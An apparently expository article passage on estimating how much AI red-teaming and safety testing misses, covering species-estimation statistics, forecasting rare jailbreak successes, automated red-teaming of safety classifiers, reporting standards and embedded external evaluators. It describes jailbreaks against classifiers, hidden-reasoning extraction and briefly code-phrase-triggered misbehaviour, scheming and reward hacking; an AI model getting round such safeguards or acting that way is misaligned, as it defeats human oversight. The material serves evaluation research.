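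Both figures can miss a large number of rare kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 more, each accounting for one success in ten million. Together they make up 0.01% of successes, so a sample of 200 successes has only a 2% chance of containing any of them. The estimates would almost certainly stay the same, even though the team had found fewer than 3% of all kinds.

Neither estimate works if the successes depend on one another. If an automated attacker resubmitted each success once, the team would have 400 successes and no kind that appeared only once. Good–Turing would then give a 0% chance that the next success is of a new kind, and Chao1 would put the total number of kinds at 30. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, can cause the opposite error. If it pays only for the first report of each kind, nobody reports repeats, every kind appears once, and Good–Turing gives a 100%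 chance however thorough the search was.

Like taxonomy coverage, both estimates also depend on how finely a team divides attacks into kinds, so it should fix its classification before counting.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers have used these methods for *fuzzing*, which automatically runs software on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, noticed that fuzzing resembles an ecologist's search for new species. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", treats each test input as a sampled organism. The input's species can be any property a tester cares about, such as the part of the program it runs, and one input can belong to several species.

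The comparison let testers use decades of ecological statistics, including an estimator that, according to I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1 ÷ *n*. For a fuzzer with a million inputs, the typical error is therefore less than 0.1 percentage points. For a red team with 200 successes, it could be up to 7 points, which is more than the 6% estimate itself. The actual error in the example is probably between 2 and 3 points, so the estimate is usable but rough.

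Böhme's approach also covers a fuzzing run that finds no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input exposes an error. An input that exposed an error would belong to a new species, so errors can't be more likely than new species. If ten million inputs produced no error and 40 parts of the program ran exactly once, the estimated residual risk is at most 4 in a million.

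The 3 ÷ *n* rule gives a tighter bound on errors for the same run, 0.3 in a million. Good–Turing is still useful because it shows whether testers are continuing to find new behavior, and they can use it without knowing how many species exist. They can also use it to project what further testing would find. In the red-teaming example, if the 12 missing kinds are equally common, each accounts for 0.5% of successes. After another 200 successes, testers would have found all but about four of them, and the chance of a new kind would have fallen from 6% to about 2%.

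These methods estimate how much a particular way of searching would find if it continued. *Assurances in Software Testing* gives the example of mutation testing, in which testers plant artificial faults in a program and count how many their tests catch. The estimated total is the number of planted faults that the tests could ever catch, which may be far below the number planted. Similarly, the estimate of 42 kinds applies to the red team's own methods, and a team with different methods might find others.

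Undiscovered failures are also much easier to estimate in fuzzing than in red-teaming. A computer can record which parts of a program ran, while a person or a model has to judge whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. The statistics suit a fuzzer that draws every input in the same way, but a red team changes its approach after each success or failure. If the team switches to a new idea once the old one stops producing new failures, a low Good–Turing estimate applies only to the old idea.

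### Two teams searching separately

Comparing two searches provides different evidence. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. In the same way, suppose that one red team finds 24 kinds of failure and another finds 40, with 16 in common. The second team found 16 of the first team's 24 kinds, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all kinds, then its 40 imply a total of 60:

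total = 24 × 40 ÷ 16 = 60

Together the teams found 48 kinds of failure, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The calculation, called *capture–recapture*, needs only a list from each team and a rule for matching entries across lists. Repeated submissions don't affect the estimate, because it doesn't depend on how often each team found each kind.

The estimate is too low when the teams tend to find the same kinds of failure. Suppose there are really 100 kinds, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each team independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 50 kinds, with 34 in common, which gives an estimated total of 74. The estimate is 26 short because both teams are good at finding the same half.

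Communication between the teams can push the estimate either way. Sharing tips increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total, while dividing the work to avoid duplication does the opposite. With only 4 kinds in common, the estimate in the first example would be 240 instead of 60. Two teams that rely on the same AI model may find and miss the same things even if they never communicate, and their high overlap would then make the search look nearly complete. Capture–recapture also can't account for an attacker who invents a kind of attack that neither team would try.

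### Extrapolating from near misses

All of these methods count failed attacks equally, but some come much closer to succeeding than others. Even a query that a model usually refuses may have a small chance of working on each attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability* and uses it to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

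Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set.
2. Take the ten highest and fit a curve to how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
3. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If *Q* is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches, then −log *Q* shrinks as a power of *n*. Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies −log *Q* by the same number. In an invented example, that number is two thirds, and the developer has tested 1,000 queries:

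| Queries | −log₁₀ *Q* | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have found no failures. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would cause a failure about once in 60 tries.

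The same curve can give an estimate of *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once. This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals generated 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

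| | Curve fitted to the ten highest | Curve fitted to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Fitting only the extremes clearly worked better, and its errors were more often cautious. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Some of those errors may be harmless, such as a forecast of one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, which is accurate enough for deciding what to investigate but not for certifying that a risk is below some limit.

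The researchers list several limits. The forecast is based on only ten values, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the test, and a small set of queries may not reach the part of the distribution where the curve applies. The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because sampling thousands of full answers per query takes a lot of compute. The results are therefore better evidence that the extrapolation works than of how often a model would help an attacker.

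The method also assumes that the elicitation probabilities of less dangerous queries help predict those of more dangerous ones. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular code phrase, every query without the phrase may have an elicitation probability near zero, and a curve fitted to those values would not predict what the phrase does.

### Hours of searching without a find

Developers often report how long people searched without finding a serious weakness. Many of these searches test classifiers, which Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes as safeguards that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Searchers usually look for a *universal jailbreak*, which Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines as one that consistently gets past the safeguards across many topics. They can therefore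 find many narrower jailbreaks without finding a universal one.

A recent example appears in 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's automated red-teaming. Two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests looking for a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and found none. The upper bound depends on what counts as an independent trial:

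| Unit | Trials without a find | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 42,000 | 1 find per 14,000 requests |
| Hour | 225 | 1 find per 75 hours |
| Team | 2 | 78% of similar teams succeed |

A team's consecutive requests are usually attempts to develop the same idea, so the first row is far too optimistic. The last row is too pessimistic if each team tried many unrelated ideas. A useful report would give the numbers of people and separate approaches as well as the hours.

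Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in February 2025 shows how much a test's result can depend on a single participant. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats over eight levels. Four teams won rewards, one of them for passing every level with a universal jailbreak. If that team counts as one participant, a challenge limited to 100 of the 339, chosen at random, would have left it out about 70% of the time. The organizers could then have truthfully reported tens of thousands of chats without the universal jailbreak that team found.

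A better searcher can make a long unsuccessful search irrelevant. Anvil, Anthropic's automated system, runs many independent Claude sessions that adjust their attacks according to the target's responses. 智东西 reports several direct comparisons:

- In tests of whether a model would reveal its hidden reasoning, human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435.
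- On 124 cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic's previous best automated system got past the safeguards in 75, while Anvil did so in 118 with a similar budget.
- On 24 combinations of a cybersecurity task and a model, Anvil succeeded in all 24, each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours. An expert team tried 22 and reported success in 11.

If the experts in the first comparison had stopped at 100,000 requests, they would have found nothing and put the upper bound on the success rate at 1 in 33,000 requests. At that rate, 435 requests would succeed only 1.3% of the time. The calculation is correct for the experts' way of searching but doesn't apply to Anvil's. The second comparison is more reliable because it doesn't depend on when a single failure was found. Anvil broke at least 43 of the 49 tasks that still looked secure after the older system's attempts.

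The expert team's count of successes, 11 or two, also depends on the definition of success. In nine of the 11, the team used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counted a success only if the protected model carried out every step. This rule is reasonable for measuring how well the safeguards hold, but real attackers don't have to follow it, so it makes the remaining risk look smaller.

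Anvil was more successful when it ran on a stronger Claude model. A search that finds no failures is therefore evidence about the attackers available at the time, and that evidence weakens as models improve. Real attackers may have trouble using Claude this way, because the attacking model's own safeguards blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions when Anthropic turned them on. But this offers little protection against someone with a capable model that lacks such safeguards.

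Measuring how much effort a successful attack takes avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on a search finding nothing. For hidden reasoning, Anthropic counted how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. Over successive versions of the safeguards, this count rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. The counts describe only one attacker, but they show that the attack still worked against the newer safeguards and needed about three times as many requests.

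Replaying a fixed set of old attacks made the safeguards look much more effective than real traffic did. The share of replayed attacks that got past the safeguards fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, while the success rate of real attempts to extract hidden reasoning from Opus 5 fell only from 18.6% to 8.1%. The two rates have different denominators, but the gap is what one would expect if attackers change their methods after the old ones stop working. For Fable 5.1, the rate in real traffic fell from 33.8% to 0%. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts, since with no successes the upper bound on the true rate is 26% after 10 attempts and 0.3% after 1,000.

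### What Anthropic's 23 of 24 counts

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find at least as much as all its bug bounty participants combined. It met the goal on October 6, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had compared its automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The best-known result is the headline of Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

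The 24 tests pair each of eight questions with three generations of classifiers. In 23 of them, Anvil's jailbreak was more severe than what people had found, and in the other one they tied. The human baseline was weak. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that yielded significantly harmful information.

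This is strong evidence that Anvil finds worse failures faster, even though the 24 results are not independent, since each question appears three times. But winning 23 of 24 comparisons doesn't show what share of all existing failures Anvil found, or even what share of those that people found. If a person finds one weakness and Anvil finds a different, more severe one, Anvil wins the comparison despite missing the person's, so it could have won all 24 without finding any of the jailbreaks that people found.

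Capture–recapture would require the number of jailbreaks that both sides found. The overlap that 智东西 reports is for types of strategy instead. Researchers sampled transcripts from both sides, and Claude described the attacks and grouped them into 54 types:

| Who used the strategy | Types |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

People therefore used 48 types and Anvil 36. Capture–recapture gives 48 × 36 ÷ 30, or about 58 types, which would mean that the two sides together missed only four. This is probably too low. Researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from, and Claude learned from text that people wrote, so the two searches are far from independent. Claude also created the 54 types from these transcripts, so the classification leaves out any strategy that does not appear in them. Even a complete list of strategies would not cover every jailbreak, because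 two attacks of the same type can exploit different weaknesses.

The table is more useful for comparing Anvil with people. Anvil covered 67% of the observed types and people covered 89%, but Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared types. The median score was also higher for the types only Anvil used (0.65) than for those only people used (0.38). Some of the 18 human-only types may appear in Anvil transcripts that the researchers didn't sample. If none do, replacing the bounty with Anvil would have removed a third of the observed strategies from the search, including some that might work better against the next classifier.

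## What a better coverage report contains

A headline such as "23 of 24 tests" can be accurate and still mislead, usually because its publisher left out something it knew, such as how weak the opposition was or what the tests excluded. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these omissions, and together the proposals fit on a form with eight entries:

| Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
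| What the figure is a share of, and what that whole leaves out | Taking a share of one list, layer or language for a share of all behavior |
| The word "rate" for an observed rate, never "probability" | Taking a test result for the chance of failure in use |
| Raw values and settings behind any rescaled score | Mistaking a change of scale or setup for a change in the model |
| The score of a trivial or random method | Crediting a method with what almost anything would achieve |
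| An interval | Treating noise as a difference |
| Separate results for rare and high-harm cases | Letting easy, common cases hide the dangerous ones |
| Search effort, and when the finds came | Taking a short or repetitive search for a clean result |
| The result that would have counted as failure | Calling any outcome a success |

The first of Yu and colleagues' ten recommendations is to state what an evaluation excludes. In their example, the designers of a jailbreak test say that it omits manipulation over several turns of conversation, so a company about to release a chatbot knows what else to test. Gaikwad wants every benchmark to come with a list of the languages, legal jurisdictions and settings it does and does not represent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar item in its checklist for benchmark designers.

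Yu and colleagues would avoid the word "probability". They would also add a safety margin when extrapolating from a test to real use, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load, and treat the failure rate on a benchmark as a lower bound on the risk in use. That is too strong as a general rule, because a benchmark made up entirely of jailbreaks will usually show a much higher failure rate than ordinary traffic. A margin makes more sense for requests of the same kind as those in the test.

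A test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios shows why a report should give raw values beside a rescaled score. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carries about 14 times the "potential-harm burden" of Claude Sonnet 5 in scenarios about suicide attempts. Both models gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%, but the researchers assumed that OpenAI's product has 59% of users and Anthropic's has 3%. Dividing each burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for Claude, so the OpenAI model did somewhat better by this measure. The 14-fold difference is useful for deciding where a fix would help the most people, but not for deciding which model to recommend to a teenager.

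A better coverage report also states the test settings, because they can affect the score. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI tested its model o1 on a mathematics competition by taking the most common of 64 answers, but used only 8 answers for o3. Part of any difference between the two scores could come from the number of answers used.

The choice of baseline can change what a result means. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The equivalent baseline for an SAE is an SAE whose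 directions are set at random and kept fixed during training.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that red-teaming researchers define three things before they compute a success rate: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks represent, and what the attackers may know and use. Ulurmak and Kurban add that researchers should fix the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise they can stop when the success rate looks good.

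Gaikwad's paper is one of the few that include the last entry on the form, a list of results that would count against its argument. It gives three. One is a finding that the harms English benchmarks miss are spread randomly over languages and jurisdictions. Equal rates of unsafe answers in English and the other five languages would have been evidence of a random spread.

### How far practice falls short

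Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The 29 expert reviewers read articles from leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, and found that only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. These percentages are rough, because agreement between two reviewers of the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the true share of articles with uncertainty estimates or tests would have to be several times 16% before intervals could be called normal practice. Safety researchers do know about the problem. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of safety benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

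*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined published scores instead of benchmark papers. It collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models and sorted them by model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsider's entries included 17% of these settings on average and the developer's included none.

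Their figure for documentation is even lower, a median of 10.7% per benchmark, or 3 fields out of 28. Many of the 28 fields come from descriptive cards generated by software, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore probably has no card, and its 10.7% partly measures how much the researchers' software had gathered rather than how much the designers had published.

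The same study gives two figures for how often different parties disagree about a score. Among pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from more than one party, 7.2% differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Among groups of results in which several organizations reported the same metric, 52% did. The second figure is the better guide to whether a repeated measurement will agree, but it comes from only 181 groups. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported results, so the study could not check them for disagreement.

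### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, and it grades the reporting, not the tests. The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the harm that the test relates to, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question
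- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, and how people or software marked the answers
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers drew out the model's best performance
- **Performance:** typical scores, uncertainty and the number of runs
- **Baselines:** human scores, or another comparison with a reason for using it
- **Interpretation:** the conclusion, what would have falsified it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for analysis before release, and any notable disagreements

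Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed and colleagues, who all worked on STREAM, used it to score three reports from spring 2025. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-documented test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. OpenAI's on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. A composite of the best entries from all three would have met 16 of the 23, which suggests that each company could improve its reporting a lot just by copying the others.

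No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full elicitation details, or the conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test but not how it would combine the tests into a verdict.

The three reports predate STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard has changed anything. They were also among the most detailed of their time. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compares seven developers. It rates Anthropic's biological and chemical reporting as highly detailed and Google's as moderately detailed, and lists none for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

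McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some of them at leading AI companies, and wrote a three-page template to make STREAM easy to adopt, but no developer appears to have formally adopted it. Reuel and colleagues compare several reporting formats, including STREAM, and write that most "remain proposals on paper".

### The form for an SAE

Suppose that a team announces: "Our SAE explains 92% of the variance at layer 20 and recovers 98% of the loss." The completed form, with invented numbers, might look like this:

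| Entry | Completed |
|---|---|
| Whole and exclusions | Squared spread of activations at one of 40 layers, over 10 million tokens of English web text. Excludes other layers, other languages, chats and agent transcripts |
| Observed rate | 92% of the variance in this text, by the ratio of averages |
| Raw values | Loss of 2.00 originally, 2.20 with the SAE, 12.00 with zeros and 7.00 with the mean activation. Compute-equivalent loss: 15% |
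| Baseline | 84% for an SAE whose directions had to stay near random ones |
| Interval | 91.5% to 92.4% over five training runs |
| Rare and high-harm cases | 71% of the variance in jailbreak attempts. The worst 1% of tokens account for 30% of the rise in loss |
| Search effort | Staff looked for entries for 40 hazardous concepts that the model can explain. Dictionaries of 1, 4 and 16 million entries contained 12, 18 and 22 |
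| Failure condition | Set before training: with fewer than 32 of the 40 concepts, the SAE is unfit for monitoring |

Both numbers in the announcement are correct, but the SAE has entries for only 22 of the 40 concepts, and the team had decided that a monitor needs 32. Someone who saw only the announcement might have installed the SAE as a monitor.

The record of the search also suggests that a bigger dictionary won't solve the problem. The first fourfold increase in size added six concepts and the second added four. If each further increase added two thirds as many as the last, the total would never pass 30. Two increases are too few to establish this pattern, but they give the team reason to test for it before training a dictionary of 64 million entries.

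### The form for a red team

The second announcement reads: "Our model resisted more than 99% of 12,000 expert attacks."

| Entry | Completed |
|---|---|
| Whole and exclusions | 200 attempts at each of 60 harmful goals, from 6 of the 9 categories on the developer's risk list. English chat only. Excludes tools, files and other languages |
| Observed rate | 0.75% of attempts succeeded. 30% of goals fell at least once |
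| Raw values | 90 successes in 12,000 attempts, 18 goals out of 60, 14 kinds of attack |
| Baseline | Repeating each request unchanged 200 times achieved 5 of the 60 goals |
| Interval | 20% to 43% of goals. In 300 attempts that the automated judge marked as failures, people found 3 successes |
| Rare and high-harm cases | 2 of the 5 goals on biological weapons fell, both with seriously harmful detail |
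| Search effort | Eight people, 400 hours. New kinds of attack in each successive 100 hours: 5, 3, 2 and 4 |
| Failure condition | None set in advance |

Attackers who can keep trying will care about the 30%, not the 0.75%. The 0.75% is also probably too low. If the judge missed successes in 1% of the attempts it marked as failures, as the sample of 300 suggests, it missed about 119, and the success rate is 1.7%. The size of this correction is uncertain because the sample is small, but counting missed successes can only raise the rate.

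The team was still finding new kinds of attack in the last 100 hours, so it stopped before the search was exhausted. The same row could include Good–Turing or capture–recapture estimates of how much the search missed. The blank in the last row may be the most useful entry, because it shows that nobody outside the company can tell whether any result would have delayed the release, even though attacks achieved two biological-weapons goals.

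### When to retire a test

A coverage report needs updating as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to commit at the start to revising, expanding or retiring a test once the leading models tie on it. Setting the rule early is sensible because developers whose models score well on a test will have a reason to keep it. They also recommend refreshing the questions, rotating hidden subsets, and publishing the spread of scores among top systems along with the best score.

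Revising an existing test can be enough to reveal a difference between models. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model picks one answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, recommends a harder version in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The newer model was better at troubleshooting virology experiments, but the easier format didn't show it. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, so designers should run both versions on the same models when they switch.

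For safety tests, "retire" should mean dropping a test from rankings, not from use, because a saturated test can still detect regressions.

### What fuller reporting costs

Each completed form fits on a page, but producing it takes a lot of work. Someone has to train a second SAE for the baseline, build a separate test set for rare cases and reread hundreds of transcripts. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists burden evaluators and duplicate work, and that earlier ones were little used. They instead propose software that fills in what it can from existing records and shows the gaps. This works for scores and settings, but it can't supply a baseline that nobody ran or a failure condition that nobody set.

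Some details could help attackers if published. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts the research question, general methods and a sample task in the public tier of its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, but warns that a finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and publishing that party's statement. Reed and colleagues would publish a sample question with the pathogen's name removed.

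The exclusions are probably the part of the red-team form most useful to an attacker, who can guess from "English chat only" where to try next. But trying another language is obvious and takes little effort. Gaikwad's whole experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer. Counts, baselines and intervals reveal almost nothing about how to carry out an attack, so the danger justifies withholding particular entries but not the whole form.

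Disagreement about denominators is harder to deal with. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models. A form doesn't settle this, but it lets a reader see that two companies used different denominators. A company can also report two denominators when both are defensible, as the red team did with attempts and goals.

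Any entry can also become a target. Ulurmak and Kurban build their survey around Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. A company could choose a weak baseline, bury one important exclusion among thirty trivial ones, or set a failure condition that no model would ever meet. Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks to the records they display. Leaving out grades removes one incentive to fill in boxes for show, but also some of the pressure to fill them in at all. A complete report can also be false. McCaslin and colleagues cite the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

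### Who checks the entries

Outside evaluators have mostly had to work with what developers chose to show them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication.

Evaluators have also tended to see a model only when it was nearly ready for release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, argues that this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on facts about the company's procedures that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. The denominator in that case is the total number of deployments, and only someone inside the company can check how many of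 them are monitored.

Two companies gave independent evaluators internal access in the autumn of 2026. One was Anthropic, whose *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions.

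The first results show how much that exception can matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Readers know this because METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty, though they are still better off than if they didn't know evidence was missing.

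OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to "meta-transparency", which lets Apollo explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's task is the closest to checking a coverage figure. Its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

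OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it. It seems fair both to criticize the pilot's restrictions and to welcome it.

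Access is also useful only if evaluators have something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators publicly try to verify or falsify each one. A completed form would give them eight such claims for every figure. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. (Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, and Solaiman is a co-author of *Evaluation Cards*.) Repeatability is especially important because OpenAI's pilots are short. Transluce's lasts six weeks, and anyone who wants to check the models OpenAI releases after that will need the settings in writing.
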